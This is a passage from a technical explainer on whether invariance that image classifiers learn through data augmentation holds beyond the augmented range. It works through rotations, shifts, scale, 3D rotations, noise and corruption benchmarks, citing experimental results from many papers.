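# Does invariance learned through data augmentation extend beyond the augmented range?

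## What is invariance, and what does data augmentation train a network to do?

Data augmentation means training a neural network on altered copies of its examples. For instance, a programmer with labelled photographs of road signs might randomly tilt, shift, resize or recolour each photograph during training while keeping its label, so that a stop sign tilted by twelve degrees is still labelled "stop". Data augmentation is nearly universal in image recognition and usually raises accuracy on new photographs. It also makes the network's output depend less on tilt, position, size or colour. A network is invariant to an alteration if the alteration does not change its output at all.

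It is harder to determine how far that invariance extends. A network trained on signs tilted by up to 30 degrees may later be given a sign tilted by 45 degrees, a kind of sign that was always upright in training, or a sign half hidden by a branch. An engineer who cites augmentation as a reason to trust a system is assuming that the invariance holds in at least some of these cases.

### Transformations, orbits and invariance

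Suppose a camera behind a car's windscreen slips in its mounting and rolls about the axis of its lens. Every sign in the image then turns by the same angle in the opposite direction. Let $x$ be the upright image, $g$ a particular rotation, such as 7 degrees clockwise, and $gx$ the rotated image. A transformation is any rule, like $g$, that turns one input into another.

A set of transformations forms a group if combining any two members gives another member of the set, one member leaves the input unchanged, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. All rotations of the plane form a group, but the rotations between -10 and +10 degrees do not, because rotating by 8 degrees and then by 7 gives 15, which is outside the range. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* that augmentation works with any set of transformations, whether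 or not they form a group. Programmers typically draw from a limited set, called the sampled range, such as rotations between -30 and +30 degrees.

The orbit of an input is everything the group can make of it. For a stop sign under rotation, the orbit is the full circle of tilted stop signs. A function $f$ is invariant under the group if

$$f(gx) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every } g,$$

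so that it takes one value on each whole orbit. The words "for every input" carry a good deal of weight in what follows.

Equivariance is a looser property than invariance. It means that the output transforms along with the input, $f(gx) = g f(x)$. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, give the example of an object detector, a network that draws boxes around the things it finds. When the image rotates, the boxes should rotate too, but their class labels should stay the same. One network can need both properties, and augmentation can strengthen both. *SEIS* (2026) scored them separately at each layer of a network with an encoder that compresses the image and a decoder that rebuilds its spatial layout. Training with augmentation raised the invariance score at the network's narrowest point from about 0.09 to 0.18, and the equivariance score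 early in the decoder from about 0.44 to 0.63.

Too much invariance can make a model less accurate. On many European signs, a white arrow on a blue disc means "ahead only" when it points up and "turn left" when it points left, so a quarter turn changes the correct label. Similarly, *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) leaves the handwritten digit 9 out of its rotation experiments because an upside-down 9 is a 6. If the true labels vary along an orbit but the model's output cannot, the model has a minimum error that training cannot reduce, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) shows. Someone therefore has to choose a range of transformations over which the label stays the same.

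### The augmentation objective

Ordinary training adjusts the weights $w$ of a network $f_w$ to make the average loss on $n$ labelled examples small, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the output departs from the correct label. Augmentation changes one thing. It averages over transformations as well:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{g \sim Q}\big[\,\ell(f_w(g x_i),\, y_i)\,\big]$$

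Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label, and $Q$ the distribution from which the training routine draws transformations, for instance rotations by angles drawn uniformly between -30 and +30 degrees. At each step, the routine estimates this average from a small batch of images. It draws one random $g$ for each image, measures the loss on the transformed images and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2020), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that these adjustments are, on average, gradient steps on the objective above.

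Drawing at random leaves gaps, and *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) counts this partial exploration of $Q$ as a source of error. When only the angle varies, ninety passes through the data give each sign ninety angles, less than a degree apart on average across a 60-degree range. But five kinds of alteration at ten strengths each give 100,000 combinations, and ninety draws cover less than 0.1% of them.

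People mostly adopted augmentation for accuracy, and the theory reflects this. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) describes it as a way to approximate the loss on the true distribution of images when the dataset is too small to represent it, by replacing each training point with a set of transformed copies. Chen and colleagues prove that averaging over the copies reduces variance, so the result depends less on which examples are in the dataset. They also find that a wider set of transformations generally reduces variance further, but introduces bias wherever the transformed images stop looking like real ones. Invariance is a welcome by-product, but no term in the objective measures it.

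The objective evaluates the network only on the images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and copies of them made with transformations that $Q$ can produce. The loss compares $f_w(x_i)$ and $f_w(gx_i)$ separately with the label, never with each other, so the two outputs can differ widely and still have the same small loss. In Lyle and colleagues' words, the aim is "to minimize a symmetrized risk, not to find a symmetric function".

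An exception is a linear model with a strictly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), for which Lyle and colleagues prove that averaging over the whole group makes the best solution exactly invariant. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) extends this to linear networks with several layers, showing that augmenting with every member of the group reaches the same optimum as constraining the network to be invariant. Deployed networks are not linear, and for those *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* describes the worst case, in which the network only memorises the invariance on its training set.

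Learned invariance is whatever invariance a network acquires from transformed examples, without its structure enforcing it. Built-in invariance follows from the structure, usually because the network applies the same weights to every transformed version of the input (weight-tying) or averages its outputs over all of them.

### Three ways of going beyond the training data

"Beyond the augmented range" can mean different things, and an experiment on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

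The simplest case is a transformation outside the sampled range, such as a camera tilt of 45 degrees when training covered tilts of up to 30 degrees. A different kind of change also counts, such as fog for a network trained only on tilts.

Augmentation code normally treats every class alike, but a class can easily end up partly varied, with training images that cover only some of the transformations other classes get. A team may switch off rotation for arrow signs because of the label problem above. Variation may also come from the photographs themselves rather than from code, and a rare sign may have only five photographs. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) observe in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* that code cannot easily supply every kind of variation. For example, a new background is much harder to produce than a new angle. Ideally, a network that has learned to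 ignore tilt on forty kinds of sign would also ignore it on the forty-first.

In the last and least obvious case, the transformation lies well inside the sampled range and the class had its full share of variation, but the image itself is unlike the training images, for example because the sign is tiny, far off-centre, or covered in stickers. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) distinguishes full from partial invariance to shifts, which applies here. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy. One example is a classifier that uses only the power spectrum, the strength of each spatial frequency in the image, because shifting a pattern leaves that unchanged. A partially invariant system gives the same output for a pattern and its shifted copy only if the pattern was in the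 training set or resembles one that was. The augmentation objective does not favour full invariance over partial invariance.

### Invariance is not accuracy

A high invariance score alone doesn't show that a network is useful, since a network that outputs "stop sign" for every image is perfectly invariant to rotation and every other change. Kvinge and colleagues measured how much the final class probabilities of several image networks changed under rotation. Networks with random, untrained weights were far more invariant than trained ones, including trained ones with rotation built into their layers. They suspect this is because an untrained network barely responds to its input.

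A network can also classify rotated images accurately even though its raw scores change with rotation. Moskalev and colleagues trained small five-layer networks on handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. With augmentation, the networks classified 94.0% of the rotated digits correctly, nearly the same as the 94.6% for networks with built-in invariance. But the augmented networks' raw scores changed a great deal as the digit rotated. Their logit error (explained below) was 98.6, against 0.00 for the networks with built-in invariance.

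A classifier's accuracy can stay the same even when its predictions change. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, give a toy example with three photographs and six copies at altered brightness. The classifier was right on a third of the originals and a third of the copies, but it gave one of the copies a different label from its original.

### Measuring invariance

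Three measures of invariance recur in the literature, ranging from coarsest to strictest. Each compares the network's output on $gx$ with its output on $x$, so none needs true labels.

The flip rate is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes under a given transformation; Azulay and Weiss call it "P(Top-1 change)". Suppose a team rotates 200 sign images by 10 degrees and the predicted class changes on 14, a flip rate of 7%. If 9 of those 14 change from right to wrong, 2 from wrong to right, and 3 from one wrong class to another, there are 7 fewer correct predictions, and accuracy falls by 3.5 percentage points, half the flip rate.

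The expected Kullback-Leibler divergence also registers changes in confidence. A classifier usually ends by turning its raw scores into probabilities, and the divergence between the probabilities $p$ for the original and $q$ for the transformed image is

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

which is zero only when the two agree. Zhou and colleagues average it over images and random transformations, and also within each class, which lets them see whether rare classes fare worse. Take one image that scores 0.9 for "stop" and 0.1 for "no entry" when upright, and 0.7 and 0.3 when tilted. Its divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.3) \approx 0.12$. The class has not flipped, but the network has become less sure. A second image that starts at the same 0.9 and 0.1 and ends at 0.4 and 0.6 does flip, with a divergence of about 0.55. The average over the two is about 0.33.

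The squared difference of logits compares the raw scores (the logits) that the network converts to probabilities. Moskalev and colleagues average half the squared distance, $\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(x) - f(gx)\|^2$. Say the logits for "stop" and "no entry" are 5 and 1 when the sign is upright, and 9 and 5 when it is tilted. Only the gap between logits affects the probabilities, and the gap is 4 both times, so "stop" gets 0.98 in each case. Flip rate and divergence are therefore both zero, but the logit measure is $\tfrac{1}{2}(4^2 + 4^2) = 16$. Whenever the logit measure is zero, the other two are also zero, but the reverse doesn't hold. The logit measure has no natural scale, since a network with larger logits throughout will tend to score higher, so 98.6 means little except beside another network's figure on the same task.

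### Average case and worst case

Each of these measures, like accuracy, needs a rule for combining results across the angles in a range. Suppose a network is tested on 100 signs at every whole degree from -10 to +10 (21 angles), and it misclassifies each sign at exactly one angle, which varies from sign to sign. Its average accuracy over the range is 20/21, about 95%. Its worst-case accuracy, which counts a sign as correct only if the network gets it right at all 21 angles, is zero.

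Real networks show a milder version of the same gap. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. They applied random rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts during training, then tested the classifiers on rotations within the same range. The worst-case figures come from testing each image at 31 evenly spaced angles.

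| Classifier | One random angle | Worst of 31 angles |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 75.36% | 24.71% |
| CIFAR-10, with augmentation | 91.14% | 76.33% |
| ImageNet, standard training | 67.90% | 44.98% |
| ImageNet, with augmentation | 69.28% | 47.25% |

On CIFAR-10, augmentation helped a great deal but still left a gap of nearly fifteen points between average and worst-case accuracy. On ImageNet, it barely improved the worst case. These figures slightly overstate worst-case accuracy, because the angles that fool a classifier do not form a single interval and a bad angle can lie between two points of the grid. The augmentation objective is an average over $Q$, and a worst-case objective would replace that average with a maximum over $g$.

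### A requirement for a road-sign camera

One requirement will serve as a running example:

> A camera roll of up to 10 degrees either way shall not change the reported class of any road sign in the operating domain.

The reported class is the label that the classifier passes to the rest of the vehicle, normally the class with the highest score. The operating domain is the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as the public roads of one country, by day and night, in dry weather and rain.

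Hu and colleagues separate two kinds of requirement for vision systems. Correctness-preservation means that accuracy must not drop under the change, and checking it requires true labels. Prediction-preservation means that the output must stay the same, whether or not it is correct. The road-sign requirement is of the second kind, so limiting how often the classifier may be wrong would need a separate requirement. For changes such as frost and blur, Hu and colleagues set the range by showing altered photographs to about 2,000 people and finding the point at which their judgement began to get worse. The 10 degrees in the road-sign requirement is instead a stipulation, which an engineer might base on how far a mounting can slip.

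## Does the invariance reach rotations, shifts and sizes outside the sampled range?

The invariance mostly doesn't extend beyond the sampled range. A network trained on a limited range of rotations or sizes usually loses accuracy soon past the edge of that range. Shifts differ slightly, because a network that is stable under a shift at one image size can be unstable under the same shift at another.

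This question calls for experiments that train a network with augmentation over a limited range and test it outside that range. If a network trained only on upright signs fails on a sign tilted by 45 degrees, that is a good reason to use augmentation, but it doesn't show how far the resulting invariance would extend. Experiments without augmentation, and experiments that test only inside the sampled range, serve as baselines below.

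### Worst cases inside the range

The earlier rotation-only figures understate the difficulty, because a real sign is often both tilted and off-centre. Engstrom and colleagues also combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction. They tried 775 combinations on each test image, from 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles. The table gives worst-case accuracy over all of them. Besides CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits.

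| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |
| Random, up to 30° | 95.79% | 58.90% | 32.90% |
| Random, up to 40° | 96.95% | 61.69% | 33.86% |
| Worst of 10, up to 30° | 97.32% | 69.17% | 52.76% |
| Worst of 10, up to 40° | 97.88% | 71.15% | 50.23% |

Standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already includes random crops, which shift the image slightly, so the top row includes some augmentation for those two datasets. Without the crops, the ImageNet figure drops to 16.52%.

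Augmentation nearly solves the problem on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the augmented network classifies 90.92% of images correctly under one random combination of rotation and shift, but only 58.90% correctly under all 775 combinations. On ImageNet, augmentation raises worst-case accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while accuracy on unaltered photographs falls from 75.96% to 65.96%.

A different training routine, "worst of 10", draws ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, which takes about six times as long. On ImageNet it helped much more than ordinary augmentation and restored accuracy on unaltered photographs to 76.14%. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also uses worst-case transformations to make networks more stable, and it too tests inside a small set of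 rotations and shifts. Neither paper directly measures a network's accuracy beyond the angles it trained on.

The rows for 40 degrees come closest to testing this, but their training range was wider than the test range. Those networks trained on rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 13%, and were tested at up to 30 degrees and 10%. With ordinary augmentation, the wider range added one to three points on each dataset. With worst-of-10 training, it lowered the ImageNet result by two and a half points. Training on a somewhat wider range than required is therefore reasonable, but the gain is small.

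A voting experiment by Engstrom and colleagues also gives some indirect evidence about accuracy outside the trained range. The network labels several randomly altered copies of the input, each rotated by up to 15 degrees more, and the most common label is used. As the paper points out, an input already tilted by 30 degrees can yield copies tilted by up to 45. For networks trained on rotations of up to 30 degrees, voting changed worst-case accuracy by -0.5 points on MNIST, +10.8 on CIFAR-10 and +11.6 on ImageNet. For networks trained up to 40 degrees, the changes were +0.7, +14.9 and +13.1. Voting helped more on all three datasets when training covered more of the angles that voting produced, as expected if accuracy drops outside the trained range. But the two sets of networks differ in other ways too, so I would not rely heavily on this comparison.

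The way the code fills the corners also matters. Rotating a square image leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues normally filled with black. When they trained with black corners and tested with corners filled by mirroring the image, or the other way round, accuracy dropped significantly, although the angles were the same. Training on a random mix of the two fills roughly matched the better result in each case. A camera that rolls produces neither kind of corner, because it records more of the real scene. Training on black-cornered rotations of up to 30 degrees therefore does not quite cover a real roll of 10 degrees.

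### Shifts at unfamiliar image sizes

Azulay and Weiss tested whether augmentation produces full or only partial invariance to shifts. They trained three copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. The first had no augmentation. The second trained on images shrunk at random and placed at a random position on a black background. The third trained on random crops of randomly enlarged images. Both kinds of augmentation move the object around the frame, so the second and third networks trained on many shifted images.

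They then moved test images by a single pixel, at a range of image sizes, and recorded the flip rate. Each augmented network became more stable mainly on images made the same way as its training images, whereas a fully invariant network would be stable at every size. Azulay and Weiss saw no sign that either had learned a general invariance to shifts, and they found a similar dependence on familiar images in large ImageNet networks.

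A one-pixel shift is far inside the sampled range of either augmentation, but the object's size was outside the range of sampled sizes. Invariance to one transformation can therefore fail because a different property of the image changes, and an engineer who checks only the range of shifts would miss this.

Azulay and Weiss also trained a network without subsampling, which did not need shifted training images to handle shifts. Most convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image, save computation by subsampling, which means keeping only every second value in each direction after some layers. Suppose a filter responds only when a corner of the sign is exactly under its centre. If the network keeps the values at even positions, it detects a corner at pixel 40 but misses the same corner at pixel 41. Without subsampling, moving the image by one pixel moves every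 response by one pixel, so a final layer that sums the responses over all positions gives the same total.

Azulay and Weiss compared two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without, which both reached about 80% accuracy. The network without subsampling was exactly invariant to shifts, even on images shrunk to sizes that never occurred in its training. This invariance covers only position, so the network gives the same answer wherever a tiny object appears, but that answer may be wrong. Avoiding subsampling also takes a lot of computation, and Azulay and Weiss did not consider it feasible for larger images.

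### Sizes

A road sign doubles in apparent size each time a car halves its distance to it, so a car's camera sees signs at a wide range of sizes. *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales* (2020) tested how well convolutional networks handle changes in size when trained without size augmentation. Each network trained on handwritten digits of a single size (1, 2 or 4, in relative units) and then classified digits at 17 sizes from one half to 8. The table gives accuracy by the ratio of test size to training size. Random guessing would score about 10%.

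| Test size ÷ training size | Training size 1 | Training size 2 | Training size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.84% | 53.57% | 44.93% |
| 0.71 | 96.10% | 95.52% | 95.19% |
| 0.84 | 98.73% | 98.87% | 98.96% |
| 1 | 99.32% | 99.38% | 99.40% |
| 1.19 | 98.50% | 98.81% | 98.71% |
| 1.41 | 85.36% | 90.31% | 92.99% |
| 2 | 36.82% | 40.85% | 47.63% |
| 4 | 14.47% | 16.68% | not tested |

Accuracy barely changes when digits are up to about 20% larger or smaller than in training. It drops noticeably when they are 41% larger, and at double the size the network gets fewer than half of them right. The three columns are very similar, so the range of sizes the network handles shifts with the size it trained on. Even an unaugmented network therefore tolerates some deviation from its training data, and augmentation extends invariance beyond the sampled range only if it does better than this.

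*Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* (2021) tested this with augmentation-like data. It trained one standard convolutional network on digits of sizes 1 to 2 and another on digits of sizes 2 to 4, with sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale so that each doubling got equal weight. Test sizes again ran from one half to 8. Training on several sizes improved recognition within the trained range but not outside it. If the networks had learned that size in general does not matter, the one trained on sizes 1 to 2 should also have improved at size 4.

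This test is about as clean as the question allows, because the transformation is simple, the labels never change with size, and the network could learn the pattern from a full doubling in size. But the images are digits on a plain background, which leaves open whether a network with richer training would behave differently.

### Rotated photographs and digits

The most direct test on large photographs comes from a July 2026 preprint, *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance*. In it, Li and Cheng (2026) propose GARI-Net, a network that processes the image alongside a second version corresponding to a half turn or a quarter turn. They compare it with an ordinary network, whose results are the relevant ones here.

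The ordinary network was Vision Mamba, which reads an image as a sequence of small patches and has about 27 million weights. Li and Cheng trained it from scratch on ImageNet with three different random seeds, using a standard augmentation package that included rotations of up to about 60 degrees either way. They tested every network at 24 rotation angles, 15 degrees apart.

| Test angles | Vision Mamba | GARI-Net, half turn | GARI-Net, quarter turn |
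|---|---|---|---|
| Within 60° of upright (9 angles) | 71.31% | 69.79% | 70.89% |
| 75–105° either way (6 angles) | 53.70% | 52.46% | 56.70% |
| 120–180° either way (9 angles) | 52.29% | 54.78% | 52.52% |

Vision Mamba lost about 18 points of accuracy outside the sampled range. The drop looks abrupt rather than gradual, because accuracy at 75 to 105 degrees was already almost as low as it was near 180 degrees. These figures are averages over several angles, so they don't show where between 60 and 105 degrees most of the drop happens.

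GARI-Net did somewhat better at the angles that its design favours. But averaged over all 15 angles outside the range, the quarter-turn version gained only 1.34 points over Vision Mamba, and each network's results varied between seeds by about a point. The gain needs independent replication because it comes from a single preprint by the method's developers. That concern applies much less to the 18-point fall, because the fall is far larger than the variation between seeds and Li and Cheng openly report that the ordinary network beat theirs inside the range.

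A harder problem is that the comparison included no network trained without rotations. Vision Mamba still classified 53% of the photographs correctly far outside the range, but some of that accuracy may not come from augmentation, since a flower photographed from above looks much the same at any angle. Measuring augmentation's contribution would require testing an unaugmented network at the same angles. The experiment shows that accuracy falls outside the range, but it doesn't rule out that augmentation still helped there.

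Li and Cheng ran a smaller experiment on MNIST, with random rotations of up to 60 degrees and random left-right flips. Their comparison network was a vision transformer (another network that reads images as patches) with about one million weights. It scored 94.03% on upright digits. It averaged 61.98% over twelve rotations 30 degrees apart and one up-down flip, with a low of 37.57%. Its score on rotated digits fell from around 95% near upright to around 40% far from upright.

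Some of this loss is unavoidable because a half turn makes 6 and 9 look like each other, but a network that classified the other eight digits perfectly would still score about 80% at that angle.

### Rotations in three dimensions

An object in space can rotate about three axes, so augmentation can cover some axes and not others. Researchers commonly test this case on ModelNet40, a collection of computer models of everyday objects in 40 classes. They train networks with rotations about some axes and test them with rotations about others. The networks receive each object as a point cloud, a list of points on its surface.

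Li and Cheng trained with random rotations of up to 60 degrees about the X and Y axes and none about Z. Their network without built-in rotation structure classified 89.59% of objects correctly in the normal pose, but an average of 26.80% when the objects were rotated about Z by 30 to 330 degrees.

This failure is striking because rotations about X and Y can be combined to produce any rotation about Z. Turning an object by 90 degrees about X, then by some angle about Y, then back by 90 degrees about X has the same effect as turning it by that angle about Z. The network was trained on rotations about X and Y, but its invariance did not extend to rotations about Z. Adding quarter-turn structure for X and Y to the network raised accuracy to 38.16%, and adding it for Z as well raised accuracy to only 38.67%, still more than 50 percentage points below accuracy in the normal pose.

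A medical example gives a more hopeful result. *An Exploratory Study into using Machine-Learning for Fast Step-by-step Emulation* (2026) trained networks to imitate slow computer simulations of removing a blood clot from an artery. One network, Erwin, failed on a rotation missing from its training data unless the data contained a very similar one. But it did well after augmentation with rotations of up to 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees), even though rotations in that range cannot turn a given vessel to face every direction.

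The paper's explanation is that each training example was a vessel with its own shape, so rotating the vessels by up to 86 degrees was enough for some vessel to point in each direction, even though no single vessel pointed in all of them. The range of rotations applied by the code can therefore be narrower than the range of orientations covered in training. The same would hold for road signs if the original photographs included tilted ones. A sign photographed at 15 degrees and rotated by another 30 gives the network an example at 45.

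### Gaps between the sampled angles

The sampled range can also have gaps. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) trained PointNet++, a standard network for point clouds, on rotations in steps of 30 degrees, with up to 8 degrees of random variation around each step. This left gaps about 14 degrees wide. At 12 angles that training had covered, PointNet++ trailed RIConv++, a network with built-in rotation invariance, by an average of 10.3 percentage points. At 24 angles in the gaps, it trailed by an average of 10.1 points. The 0.2-point difference is well within the measurement error.

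The paper takes this as evidence that the network fills in untrained angles, but the result supports that only for angles close to the trained ones. The test angles were 10 degrees apart, so all 24 that fell in the gaps, such as 10 and 20 degrees, were only 2 degrees from the nearest angle that training could produce. The paper did not test the middle of the gaps, which is 7 degrees from any training angle.

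Invariance extends less well across wider gaps. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) studied networks that identify vehicles in radar images taken from above, at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees below the horizontal. Networks trained at one angle scored about 88% on new images at that angle, but averaged 57.9% on images taken 15 degrees away. Adding a training angle on the far side of the test angle hardly helped. Networks scored 71.0% at 45 degrees when trained at 30 degrees alone, and 71.3% when trained at both 30 and 60 degrees.

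The study does not test augmentation, because its images are real recordings from different angles, which change more than the vehicle's orientation, and because the total amount of data was fixed, so extra angles meant fewer images at each. Still, it suggests that giving only the two ends of a sampled range can mislead, since a test angle can lie between two training angles and be too far from both. Random sampling leaves no gaps this large when only one angle varies, but it can when several alterations are sampled together.

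### Networks that continue past the edge

Some networks extend beyond the sampled range, but not reliably. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on a limited set of rotation angles and then requested angles outside it. This tests equivariance, since the picture should turn with the requested angle. In the main experiment, which repeated the same training with ten random seeds, accuracy on angles up to 45 degrees beyond the training range varied from 32.3% to 100%, with a mean of 68.0%.

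All the models in the paper's comparison of training sets scored 100% on the angles they were trained on, so testing only those angles would not have shown which models extend well to other angles. The paper argues that accurate extension needs closely spaced training angles, and one model trained at every whole degree from 30 to 329 did score 100% on angles up to 30 degrees outside that range. The ten main runs averaged 79.7% at the same distances, but at least one of them also reached 100%, so a single successful run is weak evidence that the spacing made the difference.

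Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*, give a small example of how the result can depend on the object. They trained a network on about 2.5 million computer-generated pictures of objects in 55 classes, each turned by up to 90 degrees either way about each of three axes. Part of the network predicts how its internal description of an object should change when the object turns. To test unseen poses, they had the network make this prediction for turns about one axis, in 5-degree steps around the full circle, and found the picture that best matched each prediction.

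The matches for a table continued reasonably well past 90 degrees, but those for a car stuck at the largest turn that training could have included. Garrido and colleagues suspect that both the internal description and the predictor contribute to the failure. The test covers two objects and has no accuracy figures, so it can't show how common either outcome is. The table may also have been easier because many tables look the same after a half turn. A table at 135 degrees would then match one at -45 degrees, which is inside the training range. A car doesn't have this symmetry because its front and back differ.

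## Does training on some colour, lighting or noise changes protect against others?

Training on one change protects against another when the two affect images in similar ways. Otherwise it often helps little or not at all. For example, adding noise to training images makes a network better at recognising blurred photographs but not foggy ones. Predicting which changes are alike is harder, and the papers on this seem at first to contradict each other.

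### Changes with no inverse

A hue shift is more like a rotation than any other change in this section. Hue is an angle on the colour circle, so a shift of 120 degrees turns red into green and a further 240 degrees turns it back. For this reason, *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette, 2024) treats hue shifts as a group. In practice, though, reversing a hue shift may not restore the original image. Image files store each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, each with a maximum. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) shifts hue by rotating colours within that three-dimensional space. This pushes some colours past the maximum, and the code then moves them to a valid colour nearby. Yang and colleagues show that shifting hue by 60 degrees and back this way leaves visible errors, while changing the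 hue value directly leaves none.

Changes in saturation, the strength of a colour, are further from forming a group because saturation has a maximum. If two pixels have saturations of 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, raising both by 0.4 gives 1 for each, and no later step can recover the difference. Noise and blur have no inverse at all. Adding random noise of strength 0.3 and then 0.4 gives noise of strength 0.5 (the square root of 0.3² + 0.4²), but adding more noise never restores the original image.

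Augmentation can cover every angle of rotation, but noise has no natural maximum, except that at some strength nobody could recognise the object. A test can therefore go beyond the sampled range with either heavier noise or a different change, such as fog.

### Stronger noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, provide some evidence on noise strength. They further trained a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise (an independent random change to every pixel value) to half of the images in each batch. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They then added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to each test image until the network got it wrong, and recorded the median size of noise at which this happened.

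The median noise size needed to cause a misclassification was 39.0 for the original network and 74.8 for the noise-trained one. The training noise had an average size of about 135 in the same units. Noise training therefore nearly doubled the network's tolerance, but half the test images still failed at little more than half the training strength. About a quarter fail with no noise at all. Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on noise of size 135 that a second network had shaped to cause as many errors as possible. The trained network's median was 136.7, so half the images had failed by roughly the strength used in training. Neither result suggests much protection against noise far stronger than the training noise.

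Training on strong noise doesn't guarantee protection against weaker noise either. On noise with standard deviations between 0.08 and 0.38, a network trained on clean images and noise of 0.5 scored 58%, compared with 67% for a network trained on those weaker strengths.

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog and truck. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on images with one kind of distortion, such as conversion to greyscale, low contrast, blur or one of two kinds of pixel noise. Their code drew the strength for each image at random from the strengths used in testing, so failure on a different distortion could not come from a lack of strong examples of the trained one.

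Each network beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on. On other distortions, training helped slightly in some cases and did harm in others. The clearest failure was between uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. People find the two about equally easy to see through, according to the paper's informal comparison, but a network trained on either one was close to chance on the other.

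Geirhos and colleagues then trained two networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one kind of noise. Both networks reached high accuracy on the eight distortions but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Training on varied distortions, including the other kind of noise, was therefore not enough by itself to protect against the missing one.

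### Noise training that did carry over

Rusak and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with the network described above. They tested it on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. Noise training raised average accuracy from 39.2% to 49.4%. Three of the 15 corruptions are themselves noise, so it is fairer to exclude them. Without them, average accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Results differed widely between corruptions.

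| Corruption | Original network | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 57% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% |
| Frost | 38% | 44% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% |
| Brightness | 68% | 68% |
| Contrast | 39% | 39% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% |

The bottom three rows are the benchmark's closest equivalents to changes in lighting, and noise training did not improve results on them. A plausible reason is that fog and low contrast change the whole image smoothly, whereas noise changes each pixel separately. When Rusak and colleagues repeated the training on another network, InceptionV3, results on all three improved, but only by 0.4 to 2.3 points.

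Training on one kind of change can also make a network much worse at another. Adversarial training uses tiny pixel changes computed to cause errors. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 5.8% accuracy on fog, compared with 45.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and 7.8% on contrast changes, compared with 39.1%.

### Measuring how alike two changes are

If noise training helps with blur but not with fog, it would be useful to know this before testing. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) proposes a distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption, called the minimal sample distance.

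1. Take an image network trained with only the usual light augmentation. Its last hidden layer turns any image $x$ into a list of numbers, $\hat f(x)$.
2. Describe a single transformation $t$, such as a blur of one particular strength, by how much it moves those numbers on average over 100 images: $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)]$.
3. Describe the corruption by the average of $f(c)$ over 100 random examples $c$ of it.
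4. Draw a set $A$ of 100,000 random transformations from the augmentation scheme and keep the distance from the corruption's average to the closest of them:

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|$$

Suppose each list had only two numbers, the corruption's average were (4, 0), and an augmentation scheme drew three transformations at (0, 3), (0, -3) and (4, 1). The closest transformation is 1 away from the corruption's average. The average of the three is about 2.7 away, which would wrongly suggest that the scheme is barely related to the corruption.

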